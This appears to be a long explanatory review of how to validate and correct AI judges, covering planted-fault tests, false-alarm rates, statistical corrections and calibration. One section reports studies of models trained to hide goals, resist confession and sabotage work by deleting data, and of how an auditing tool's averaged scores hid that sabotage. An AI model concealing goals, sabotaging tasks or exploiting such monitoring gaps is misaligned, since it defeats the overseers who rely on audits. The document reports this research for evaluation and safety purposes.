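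Next, the evaluator has to confirm that the fault is present and that the judge could find it. Deleting a laboratory check often leaves the agent's final answer unchanged, in which case a judge that reads only the answer cannot detect the deletion. The test material may also have unintended defects. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a length limit that silently cut short the texts from one of the models generating test cases, which produced a spurious finding about judges. Larger samples, a replication, a plausible mechanism and a controlled experiment all made the finding look more convincing, and only reading the texts by hand exposed the problem.

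The judge also has to assess the clean original of every faulty copy, because removing the fault should remove the flag. Ghafouri's main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge flags only the faulty copy, minus the share in which it flags only the clean one. A judge that flags everything scores zero. Sixty more copies with harmless edits, such as reordered fields, help show whether a judge is reacting to the editing rather than the fault.

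Finally, the tester mixes all the cases, hides which are which, and counts misses and false alarms separately for each type of fault. A team can reuse the finished set as an anchor set to check later whether the judge has changed.

Ghafouri ran 416 faulty copies, the clean runs and the harmless edits past six judges. All six were open-weight models, which anyone can download. Averaged over the six, the results depended heavily on how much of the record the judges could see:

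| What the judge saw | Discrimination, answer unchanged by fault | Discrimination, answer changed by fault | Clean runs flagged | Most dangerous errors missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.01 | 56% | 11% |
| Also the agent's tool calls | 0.49 | 0.10 | 44% | 0% |
| Also the system's responses and the agent's reasoning | 0.80 | 0.69 | 8% | 8% |

The top row shows why the clean originals are necessary. Judges that saw only the final answer flagged 89% of the most dangerous errors, but they could not tell faulty runs from clean ones. Judges that also saw the tool calls flagged all of the most dangerous errors, partly because they flagged nearly half of the clean runs too. The test included only 12 of these errors, so the last column is a rough guide at best.

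Showing the judges the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it lowered their discrimination on misreported clinical values by 0.18. The benchmark's own grader did worse than the judges on skipped laboratory checks, passing all 38. Combining the AI judges with the rule-based checker caught 97% of the planted errors. However, the checker looks for much the same errors Ghafouri planted, so it would probably do worse on errors nobody had thought of.

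### The Judge Reliability Harness

Researchers at the RAND Corporation have automated much of this work. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, present free software that takes a set of cases and a judge, and generates altered cases of several kinds:

- It rewrites an answer so that the correct verdict flips.
- It changes only the layout, wording or length, which should leave the verdict alone.
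- It submits identical copies, to test whether the judge repeats itself.
- It writes new answers to match each level of a scoring scale.
- It edits an agent's transcript to introduce a violation, or to bring the transcript into line with the scoring guide.

The evaluation covered four judges and four benchmarks. The judges gave the expected verdict 63% to 79% of the time on FORTRESS, which concerns misuse that threatens public safety, and 61% to 74% of the time on HarmBench, which concerns harmful content. On PERSUADE, a set of school essays scored from 1 to 6, they matched the expected score only 37% to 53% of the time, though most misses were by about a point.

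When the software rewrote FORTRESS answers to flip the correct verdict, the judges averaged 50%, no better than chance. Some of those rewrites may not have changed the answer enough, although a human reviewer had accepted them all.

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes impair judges' performance more than wording changes do, but the evidence for this is weak. On PERSUADE, the judges averaged 37.5% on identical copies of the essays and between 35% and 52.5% on reformatted ones, so reformatting can hardly explain the low scores. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing impaired performance more than reformatting did. Only the HarmBench results clearly fit the conclusion, and each test used only a few cases.

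The agent transcripts came from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks. Each judge read 16 transcripts with a planted violation and 16 that the software had changed to comply with the scoring guide.

| Judge | Planted violations missed (of 16) | Corrected transcripts flagged (of 16) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 1 |

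Opus and Gemini have the same overall accuracy, 81%, but Opus missed more violations and Gemini raised more false alarms. That difference would matter a great deal to a company screening for dangerous behaviour. But with only 16 cases of each kind, a difference of three mistakes could easily be chance, so this evidence is too weak to choose between the two judges.

Human reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts edited to add violations, but only 2 of the 16 edited to remove them. Dev and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o, which made the edits, being trained for safety in a way that kept it from writing convincing misconduct. Without the corrections, some transcripts labeled as violations would probably have contained none, and correct verdicts on them would have been counted as misses.

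### Too many false alarms at MagicSchool

MagicSchool sells AI tools to schools and uses AI judges to check the tools' output for failures. Each judge looks for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a child's distress or getting the mathematics wrong, and its flags go to analysts who decide whether to change the product. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) reports that the judges raised about 140,000 flags in six months and that a second AI judge did not confirm 94% of them.

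The team had tried testing its judges on random samples of real conversations, but true failures were too rare to affect the results, so it built two artificial sets. It uses the first, which has 2,482 difficult requests with ordinary AI responses, to measure how often the judges raise flags. It uses the second, which has 570 egregious failures, between 12 and 79 for each judge, to check whether the judges still catch the worst cases.

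The team then revised 21 judges to flag less readily. It reworded the scoring guides so that only clear failures counted, chose the best model for each judge and, for 16 of them, required up to five repeated runs to agree before raising a flag. Flags on the first set fell from 4,002 to 88, while the number that people confirmed as real rose from 24 to 43, raising precision from 0.6% to 48.9%. All 21 judges caught every egregious failure, whereas the earlier versions had caught between 73% and 100%, depending on the judge.

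Analysts clearly benefited from having one-fiftieth as many flags to read. The precision figures are less reliable. The team tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases that it used to report the improvement, and it left out five judges that it could not get to work well enough. It also checked the old flags partly with fixed rules and the new ones entirely by hand, so the increase from 24 real failures to 43 on the same responses could mean either that the new judges are better at finding failures or that the rules wrongly rejected some real failures among the old flags.

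The perfect score on egregious failures is little evidence of how well the judge catches subtle ones. Reviewers dropped every borderline case from that set and kept the others only if several AI judges also agreed that they were failures. Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular and say they found no other way to build a stable test. The new scoring guides often include instructions to pass anything that is a matter of judgement, or any failure that does not dominate the response. The test therefore excludes the failures that this change was most likely to let through.

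Requiring repeated runs to agree has a similar effect. Suppose a judge catches a glaring failure 99% of the time and a subtle one 70% of the time, and that its runs are independent. All five of five runs will catch the glaring failure 95% of the time but the subtle one only 17% of the time. Runs of the same model are far from independent, so the real drop in detecting subtle failures would be smaller, but testing only on glaring failures could not reveal it.

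In one of the difficult requests, a student mentions in the middle of schoolwork having written a note the night before, and the AI carries on with the schoolwork. Some candidate versions of the student-safety judge passed that response, so the team rejected them. A set with many subtle cases like this, scored separately from the egregious ones, would be a much better test of what the softer scoring guides miss.

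### Auditing agents and models with planted behaviours

An auditing agent is an AI agent that investigates another model and reports any hidden or unwanted behaviour it finds. Researchers test one by training a model to misbehave in a known way and seeing whether the agent detects the misbehaviour.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three auditing agents. The first tried to uncover a goal that a model had learned to keep secret. It succeeded in 13% of attempts, or 42% when many copies worked in parallel and pooled their findings. The second wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers named in advance, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. The third held hundreds of conversations with each model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a human had to pick these out from many suspicious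 transcripts.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in some models by training them on conversations that display it, and in others by training them on fictional documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. An investigator agent questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the behaviour was right.

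The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best extra tool, which used a second AI model to generate varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered about as much. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest kind of model, which was trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession, and in 22.2% on the hardest, which was trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confession. A company that tested its auditing agent on only one kind of model would badly misjudge how good the agent was.

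AuditBench cannot measure an investigator's false-alarm rate, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and an investigator can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. An investigator that reported ten faults in every model, even harmless models, could score well and still be useless to a company deciding whether to release a model.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and added two benign ones. A researcher who did not know which was which had two hours to study the results from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, which uses one AI model to probe the target and another to judge the transcripts. The researcher identified all five correctly, though the benign models also raised some suspicion. The sabotaging models did not try to hide what they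 were doing, so this was an easy version of the task.

Petri's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The researcher caught the other two by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Petri's judge had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but the evidence was lost when the software averaged scores and condensed summaries over thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other odd behaviour. If the team had validated only the judge's verdicts on single transcripts, it would have missed this problem with combining the results.

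This is useful evidence about Petri's judge, but three saboteurs are too few to estimate an error rate. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) warns that the judge's scores are rarely useful in absolute terms and advises users to calibrate the judge against transcripts they have reviewed by hand. *Petri* also reports slight evidence that some judges favour models from their own family. For *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic had three judges from different companies score every transcript.

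Petri's summaries did not help the investigator in AuditBench either. It succeeded in 30.9% of runs with the summaries and 35.5% without them. When it had the summaries, it questioned the target model about a third as often and spent much of that questioning on suspicions it had picked up from them.

### Whether planted faults are too easy to find

The main objection to all these tests is that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. If so, a judge's sensitivity to planted faults will overstate its sensitivity to natural ones.

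In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) used AI to plant 1,164 contradictions in copies of 257 AI research papers and tested whether AI review systems noticed them. People who read 50 of the planted passages rated only 8% as obviously written by AI, but they rated 34% as not flowing coherently from sentence to sentence. This incoherence could give a review system an unfair clue.

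The review systems also caught fewer contradictions the further they were from a paper's main claims. A tester can therefore make a planted test easier or harder by choosing where to put the faults, so a single detection rate means little without a description of where they were put.

Even planted faults that look natural may be unrepresentative of real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), people mistook 84% of AI-written student programs for human work and rated their errors as more plausible than real students' errors. Yet two neat kinds of bug made up 68% of the AI's errors, while 28% of the real programs had errors that fitted none of the standard categories. Asking reviewers whether each planted fault looks realistic will not reveal this, because it only shows in the set as a whole.

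Studies of models with planted behaviours suggest that crude planting can make a behaviour either easier or harder to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small models with seven techniques. When they mixed the behaviour into a model's normal training, which is closer to how a real fault might arise, tools that inspect a model's internal workings were often worse at finding it. But Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined some of those models and found that planting can also damage a model's general abilities. One inspection tool did better on the less damaged models. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that the planted behaviour does not appear without its trigger, and that the model otherwise talks and reasons like the original.

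Until there is better evidence, it is safest to treat a judge's sensitivity on planted faults as an upper limit. The test can reveal a problem with the judge, but a judge that finds every planted fault may still miss natural ones. Teams can partly address this by saving every natural violation they find and testing the judge on those too. These violations need to come from somewhere other than the judge's own flags, which include only the ones it caught. User complaints are one such source, and MagicSchool's analysts investigate them for this reason.

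## Correcting the figures a judge produces

A team that has estimated its judge's sensitivity and specificity can correct the overall rates the judge produces, such as the share of agent runs that break the rules or the share of questions a new model answers correctly. People often quote these rates. The correction takes one line of algebra, but it doesn't show which individual verdicts are wrong, and the corrected rate can be so uncertain that the team would have gotten a better estimate from the human labels alone.

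### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Flagged cases come from two groups: the violations that the judge catches and the innocent cases that it wrongly flags. If θ is the true violation rate, then on average

observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

For the 10,000 transcripts in the worked example, this is 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.067. The gap between 6.7% and the true 2% is a bias, so running the judge on a million transcripts would not shrink it.

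The raw figure is too high when violations are rare and too low when they are common. For this judge, false positives and false negatives cancel out only if a third of the transcripts contain violations. Raw figures also understate differences between models. A lenient judge of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, would score a model that is right half the time at 60% and one that is right 95% of the time at 87%. The 45-point gap between them would shrink to 27 points.

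Solving the equation for θ gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 ÷ 0.85 = 0.02, which is the right answer. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues adapted it to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

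The formula's denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags non-violations as often as violations. When J is close to zero, dividing by it turns small errors in the other figures into large errors in the result.

### How uncertain the corrected figure is

In practice, sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give this approximate variance for the corrected rate, where p is the observed rate, n the number of transcripts judged, m₀ the number of labelled innocent cases and m₁ the number of labelled violations:

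variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] ÷ J²

Suppose the company in the example has labels for 450 innocent transcripts and 50 violations, and they give the estimates 0.95 and 0.90. The three terms in the square brackets are then:

| Source of uncertainty | Term | Share of total |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 judged transcripts | 0.0000063 | 6% |
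| Specificity, from 450 innocent cases | 0.0001014 | 94% |
| Sensitivity, from 50 violations | 0.0000007 | under 1% |

They sum to 0.0001083. Dividing by J² (0.7225) gives a variance of 0.00015, whose square root is 0.0122. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 2.4 percentage points. The interval around the corrected estimate of 2.0% therefore runs from −0.4% to 4.4%, which includes zero.

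Most of the uncertainty in the corrected rate comes from specificity, because almost every transcript is innocent. An observed rate of 6.7% would mean a violation rate of 0.8% if the true specificity were 0.94 instead of 0.95, and 3.1% if it were 0.96. Labelling another 50 violations would leave the interval at 2.4 points. Narrowing it to one point would take about 3,900 labelled innocent cases. A judge with a specificity of 0.99 would also narrow the interval, to about 1.1 points with the original 500 labels.

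The simple formula is unreliable for small samples. If a judge makes no mistakes on 50 labelled violations, the formula gives no uncertainty for its sensitivity. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend avoids this by adding one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error to each labelled group. It also adjusts the observed rate in a similar way, shifts the centre slightly and cuts off values below 0 or above 100%. In the example, it runs from 0 to 4.3%. In simulations with 1,000 judged cases and 200 labels, this interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while an interval around the raw rate almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate.

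### What the labels cost

Agent transcripts are slow to label. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, report that an evaluator takes about 24 to 36 minutes per customer-service conversation, or 10 to 15 conversations in a six-hour day. The evaluators compare each conversation with a transcript of how it should have gone and trace every speech-recognition error, so simpler labelling would be faster. At their pace, one person would need 33 to 50 days for 500 labels and 260 to 390 days for 3,900. Having two people label each case would double the total labour.

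It therefore matters which cases people label. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set, perhaps 10 cases of each kind, and then dividing the rest of the budget by this rule:

m₀ ÷ m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) ÷ (1 − sensitivity)]

In the example, the ratio is about 9.8, so 500 labels would cover 454 innocent cases and 46 violations. An equal split would widen the interval from 2.4 to 3.2 points.

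The rule is only approximate because it uses the judge's raw rate, which is more than three times the true rate here. Minimising the variance formula directly would put 486 labels on innocent cases and 14 on violations. That would narrow the interval by less than a tenth of a point, and 14 violations are far too few to show what the judge misses, so the cruder rule is better.

### When human labels alone do better

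A team with 500 human labels could also ignore the judge. If people label 500 transcripts chosen at random and find violations in 2% of them, the interval around that rate is about plus or minus 1.2 points, half as wide as the interval from the corrected judge, which uses the same number of labels plus 10,000 AI verdicts. By the same formula, about 130 random human labels would give an interval as narrow as the corrected judge's.

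The corrected judge can win when the true rate is near the middle and the judge is very accurate. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity q, unlimited cases to judge and a large random labelled sample, Lee and colleagues show that it has the lower variance if

θ(1 − θ) ≥ q(1 − q) ÷ (2q − 1)²

No judge with q below about 0.854 can meet this condition. A judge with q = 0.9 meets it if the true rate is between 17% and 83%. At a true rate of 2%, q has to be at least 0.98. According to their conference poster, none of the judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena was good enough, though the stronger ones came closer.

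### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) also combines a few human labels with many AI verdicts, but without estimating sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample, and the team subtracts the average label from the judge's average verdict on that sample. The team then subtracts this difference from the judge's rate on the rest of the traffic. In the example, the judge makes 490 false alarms and misses 20 violations, so it overcounts by 470 in 10,000, or 4.7 percentage points. Subtracting 4.7 points from the judge's 6.7% gives 2.0%.

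A refinement called PPI++ lets the team choose how much weight to give the judge:

estimate = labelled violation rate + λ × (judge's rate on all traffic − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

PPI++ is the same as ordinary PPI when λ = 1 and ignores the judge when λ = 0. The best λ in the example is about 0.25. If the judge flagged 8% of the labelled sample but only 6.7% of all traffic, the sample probably contains slightly too many violations. PPI++ would then lower the violation rate from the human labels by a quarter of the difference, or about 0.3 percentage points.

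Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that when the labels are a random sample and the judge is imperfect, PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, and that PPI++ with the best λ does at least as well as PPI. Their formulas give these approximate 95% intervals for the example, with 500 random labels:

| Method | Interval, in percentage points |
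|---|---:|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±2.3 |
| PPI | ±2.0 |
| Human labels alone | ±1.2 |
| PPI++ | ±1.1 |

PPI++ is the only one of the three corrections that improves on using the human labels alone, and the improvement is small. Adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts helps about as much as adding 140 human labels.

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena. For each of three pairs of models, they used a tenth of the votes (41 to 49) as labels and had GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 judge the rest. The 90% intervals from Rogan-Gladen were 76 to 96 points wide, which is nearly useless for a win rate that must be between 0 and 100%. Those from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide, still wider than the 23 to 26 points that the standard formula gives for the human votes alone. The judges were poor, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46, and their verdicts seem to have added nothing.

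### What has to stay the same

PPI loses its advantage if the labelled sample differs from the material the judge is assessing. Suppose the company uses its 450 innocent cases and 50 violations as if they were a random sample. Violations make up 10% of that set but only 2% of the traffic. The judge overcounts by just 3.5 points on the labelled set, so PPI would estimate the violation rate at 3.2%. PPI++, with λ tuned on the same set, would estimate it at 5.8%, while Rogan-Gladen would still give 2.0%.

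Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation. They kept the true rate in the test material at 50% and varied it in the labelled sample from 25% to 75%. Of the five estimators they compared, only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased throughout.

The result holds only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the labelled sample as in the test material, though the violation rate may differ. Even then, the estimator is exactly unbiased only if sensitivity and specificity are known. Estimating them from labels leaves a small bias, which shrinks as the number of labels grows.

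This condition is easy to break:

- The innocent cases in the labelled sample may be easier than those in real traffic. If the judge's specificity is 0.97 on the labelled cases but 0.95 on the traffic, the correction returns 4.3% instead of 2.0%.
- The labelled violations may be planted ones. If sensitivity is 0.90 on those but 0.70 on natural violations, an observed rate of 6.7% means a true rate of 2.6%.
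- The team may have chosen cases to label by the judge's verdict. If it labels 250 flagged and 250 cleared transcripts, about 183 of the roughly 432 innocent ones will be false alarms. Specificity then looks like 0.58, and the corrected violation rate is negative. To avoid this, the team has to weight each label by the number of transcripts it represents.

If the judge's accuracy depends on something measurable, such as response length, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for short and long responses, correcting each group and averaging the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also presents a version of its correction for judges whose accuracy varies between groups of outputs. But each extra group needs its own labels, which worsens the shortage of labels.

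### Comparing two models with one labelled sample

Because Rogan-Gladen tolerates a change in the violation rate, a team might label one model's outputs and reuse the error rates for every other model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go. Two judges marked answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. The estimates of its lead, in percentage points with 95% intervals, were:

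| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, one shared labelled sample | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, a sample for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, a sample for each model | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

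The shared correction increased the raw error and gave the wrong winner with apparent confidence. Both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen but only 0.09 on Gemma, barely better than guessing. PPI++ identified the right winner but overstated its lead.

A team can look for this problem by comparing J between the models, but the check is weak. On mathematics questions, the confidence intervals for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, when the true gap between the models was 0.3 points. The check also needs labels for every model, which requires much of the labelling that sharing a correction is meant to avoid.

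Fiedler recommends that anyone who publishes a judge's figures say whether and how they were corrected, whose outputs people labelled and how many, and what the intervals cover. The report should also give sensitivity, specificity and J, plus the difference in J if it compares models. If these look bad, the right response is to make a weaker claim, not to search for the estimator that gives the most pleasing result.

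### A regression for finding out what a judge's errors depend on

Sensitivity and specificity do not show why a judge treats two models differently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) proposes a regression for this in *Skewed Score* (2025). It treats each score as the combined effect of several factors, such as who graded the answer, which model wrote it and how long it was. For a judge that passes or fails answers, a simple version is

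log-odds of a pass = β₀ + β₁ × (AI grader) + β₂ × (model A) + β₃ × (AI grader and model A)

Here β₁ measures how much more lenient the judge is than people, β₂ how much better people think model A is than model B, and β₃ any extra favour the judge shows to model A. Suppose people pass 60% of A's answers and 50% of B's, while the judge passes 75% of A's and 50% of B's. The odds of a pass are then 1.5 times as high for A as for B when people grade, and 3 times as high when the judge does. The judge therefore favours A by an extra factor of 2, even though it passes B's answers at the same rate as people do.

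The Bayesian method described in AISI's *LLM judges on trial* gives a range of plausible values for each effect, with their probabilities. It works for pass-or-fail verdicts, scores on a scale and counts of mistakes. A hierarchical version separates the quirks of individual graders from the average difference between human and AI graders.

*Skewed Score* gives the example of a researcher who suspects that a judge favours a model from its own family, and brings in a second judge from another family. The estimates suggest favouritism, but their ranges overlap, which a table of average scores could easily have hidden. *Skewed Score* therefore recommends collecting more data before drawing a firm conclusion.

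The regression can estimate only the effects included in it. It also compares graders with one another without establishing which is right. If people and the judge disagree about long answers, the regression can measure the disagreement, but this is evidence of an error by the judge only if the human scores are accurate. The regression is therefore better suited to diagnosing a judge than to producing a corrected total.

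### Why judges save few labels on the strongest models

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that an AI judge helps least when the model it evaluates is better than the judge. Developers most want help evaluating their newest model, which may well be better than any available judge.

Raw verdicts can even reverse a ranking. This happens, for example, when a weaker model's answers to yes-or-no questions serve as the marking key and the stronger models get right everything the weaker one gets right. The stronger models can then differ only on questions where the key is wrong. A model loses a mark for each of those questions it gets right, so the best model comes last.

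A judge's raw scores can be wrong even when it agrees with the true labels on most answers. If it agrees on 85% of each model's answers, its score for any model can still be up to 15 points too high or too low. Because the errors for two models can go in opposite directions, the raw scores are guaranteed to rank them correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points.

Correction methods such as PPI can remove the judge's bias, so Dorner and colleagues ask how many human labels these methods save. They show that no unbiased estimator has lower variance than PPI with the best λ when verdicts are pass-or-fail and the items for human labelling are chosen at random. With unlimited AI verdicts, using n human labels with this method gives the same precision as using n ÷ (1 − ρ²) human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels.

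Their main theorem assumes that the judge's agreement with the true labels is at least 50% but no higher than the share of answers that the evaluated model gets right. Under that assumption, ρ² is at most one-half, so even unlimited verdicts from the judge cannot replace more than half of the human labels. A judge that passed every answer without reading it would agree with the true labels exactly as often as the model was right, so the theorem covers every judge with at least 50% agreement that is no more accurate than this one.

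Suppose a model gets 90% of answers right, and the judge correctly grades 88% of the right answers and 88% of the wrong ones. The formula then gives a factor of 1.49, so 1,000 labels combined with any number of AI verdicts would be about as informative as 1,490 labels alone.

The theorem can apply even when the judge is not weaker than the model in any ordinary sense. In the worked example, the judge agrees with the labels on 94.9% of transcripts, which is below the 98% of transcripts that are innocent. Each label is therefore worth at most two, and in this case at most 1.29.

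In tests on the question-answering benchmark MMLU, Dorner and colleagues found that the gain stayed below a factor of two, and was often much smaller, unless leading models of the time judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the gain sometimes came close to two but never reached it. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of a plain right or wrong raised the gain somewhat, to slightly above two when Llama 3.1 405B judged a model about 5% less accurate than itself. These models are old, but the theorem does not depend on which models are involved, so the limit still applies to better judges if the models they judge improve as quickly.

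A judge can reduce the number of labels needed by more than this if judging is much easier than doing the task. Under a more general version of the theorem, the limit rises to 2 ÷ ε for a judge that makes a fraction ε of the evaluated model's mistakes. With a judge that makes a tenth of the model's mistakes, each label could therefore be worth up to 20 labels used without a judge. A judge that can run a program and check its output might be that accurate, but one that has to assess a difficult proof by reading it is much less likely to be.

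The limit also assumes that people label cases chosen at random from the full set, which a company with a screener often doesn't need to do. If reviewers already read all 670 flagged transcripts in the example, they will find the 180 violations among them. The only unknown is the number of violations among the 9,330 cleared transcripts, so all the new labels should go there. If people read 500 of those at random and find one violation, the 95% interval for the overall rate runs from about 1.8% to 2.8%. This interval is much narrower than the one from the Rogan-Gladen correction, and it requires no estimate of the judge's specificity.

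## Deciding which single verdicts to trust: confidence, panels and shared errors

In the worked example, the company can use a corrected total to estimate that about 180 of its 670 flags are real violations, but not to identify which ones. To decide whether to act on a particular flag, it needs evidence about that flag. The usual candidates are the judge's own confidence and the verdicts of other judges.

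### Checking a judge's confidence

A judge can state its confidence as a number when asked, or software can read off the probability that the model assigned to its verdict. Either figure is useful only if verdicts with higher confidence are right more often. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the verdict is right. To check it, a team takes a labelled sample, groups the verdicts by confidence, and compares each group's average confidence with its actual accuracy. Here is an invented example with 500 verdicts:

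| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Correct verdicts | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50–70% | 50 | 60% | 33 | 66% | 6 points |
| 70–90% | 150 | 80% | 105 | 70% | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 300 | 96% | 246 | 82% | 14 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each group:

ECE = (50 × 0.06 + 150 × 0.10 + 300 × 0.14) ÷ 500 = 0.12

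A perfectly calibrated judge would have an ECE of 0. This one is overconfident in the top group, where overconfidence matters most. Someone who acted on every verdict in that group would expect 4% of them to be wrong, but 18% would be. The gap in the first group could easily be noise, because an accuracy measured on 50 verdicts has a margin of error of about 13 points.

A screener can have a low ECE even when its confidence in its flags is far too high. The screener in the worked example is right on 94.9% of transcripts, so if it attached a confidence of 95% to every verdict, its ECE would be 0.001. Yet only 27% of its flags are right, compared with 99.8% of its clearances. A team should therefore check calibration separately for flags and clearances.

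Validation also needs to test whether confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, which a constant 95% cannot do. The usual statistic is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence separates them no better than chance.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) measured both on comparisons of chatbot answers. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human majority on 72% of pairs. Its ECE was about 0.22 whether the researchers used its probabilities or asked it for a number. Its AUROC was 0.64 for the probabilities and 0.55 for the stated number. The much smaller Mistral 7B had an ECE of 0.37 to 0.41. These models are old, so the figures don't predict how a current judge will perform, but they are a reason to test it.

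Running the same judge again is a poor substitute for a confidence figure, because a judge can repeat its wrong scores, as both judges Tiwari tested did.

Jung and colleagues had more success with a method called Simulated Annotators. They queried the model five times, each time showing it five examples of one person's past choices, and averaged the probabilities. This cut GPT-4 Turbo's ECE from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised its AUROC to 0.72. Imitating real people probably accounts for little of the improvement, since examples with random labels also lowered the ECE, to 0.113.

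### Letting the judge abstain

In selective evaluation, the judge rules only on cases where its confidence reaches a threshold. The rest go to a stronger judge or a person, much as Texas sends low-confidence essays to human scorers. Raising the threshold makes the judge's verdicts more accurate but passes on more cases.

*Trust or Escalate* describes how to choose the threshold with a statistical guarantee. People first label a calibration set, which had 500 cases in the main experiments. The software starts with a very high threshold and lowers it in steps. At each step, it counts the verdicts above the threshold that disagree with the human labels and calculates an upper limit for the true disagreement rate. It stops before that limit exceeds the rate the user will tolerate.

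Suppose the user wants at least 90% agreement with people and accepts a 10% risk that the procedure will fail. At a threshold of 0.95, 100 verdicts qualify and 5 disagree with people. The upper limit on the disagreement rate is 9.1%, which is below the 10% allowed, so this threshold is acceptable. At 0.90, 200 verdicts qualify and 16 disagree. That is only 8%, but the upper limit is 11.0%, so the threshold stays at 0.95.

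This caution made the method more reliable when Jung and colleagues tested it on pairs of text summaries. They used three judges, from cheapest to most expensive: Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. Each case went to the next judge only if the previous one was not confident enough. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the method reached its 90% target in 90.8% of splits and ruled on 55.7% of the cases. Using GPT-4 Turbo alone, with the lowest confidence threshold at which its observed agreement met the target, covered about as many cases (57.7%) but reached the target in only 47.5% of splits.

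On votes from Chatbot Arena, the method met its target of 85% agreement with people in 91.0% of splits and ruled on 63.2% of cases. GPT-4 Turbo made fewer than a fifth of those rulings. When GPT-4 Turbo had to judge every case, it agreed with people about 78% of the time.

In both experiments, the judges declined more than a third of the cases, leaving them for someone else to decide. These cases were also harder for people. On the Chatbot Arena cases that the judges declined, an average of 82% of human raters chose the majority answer, compared with 90% on the cases the judges decided. One person's opinion is therefore weaker evidence on a case the judges declined than on one they decided.

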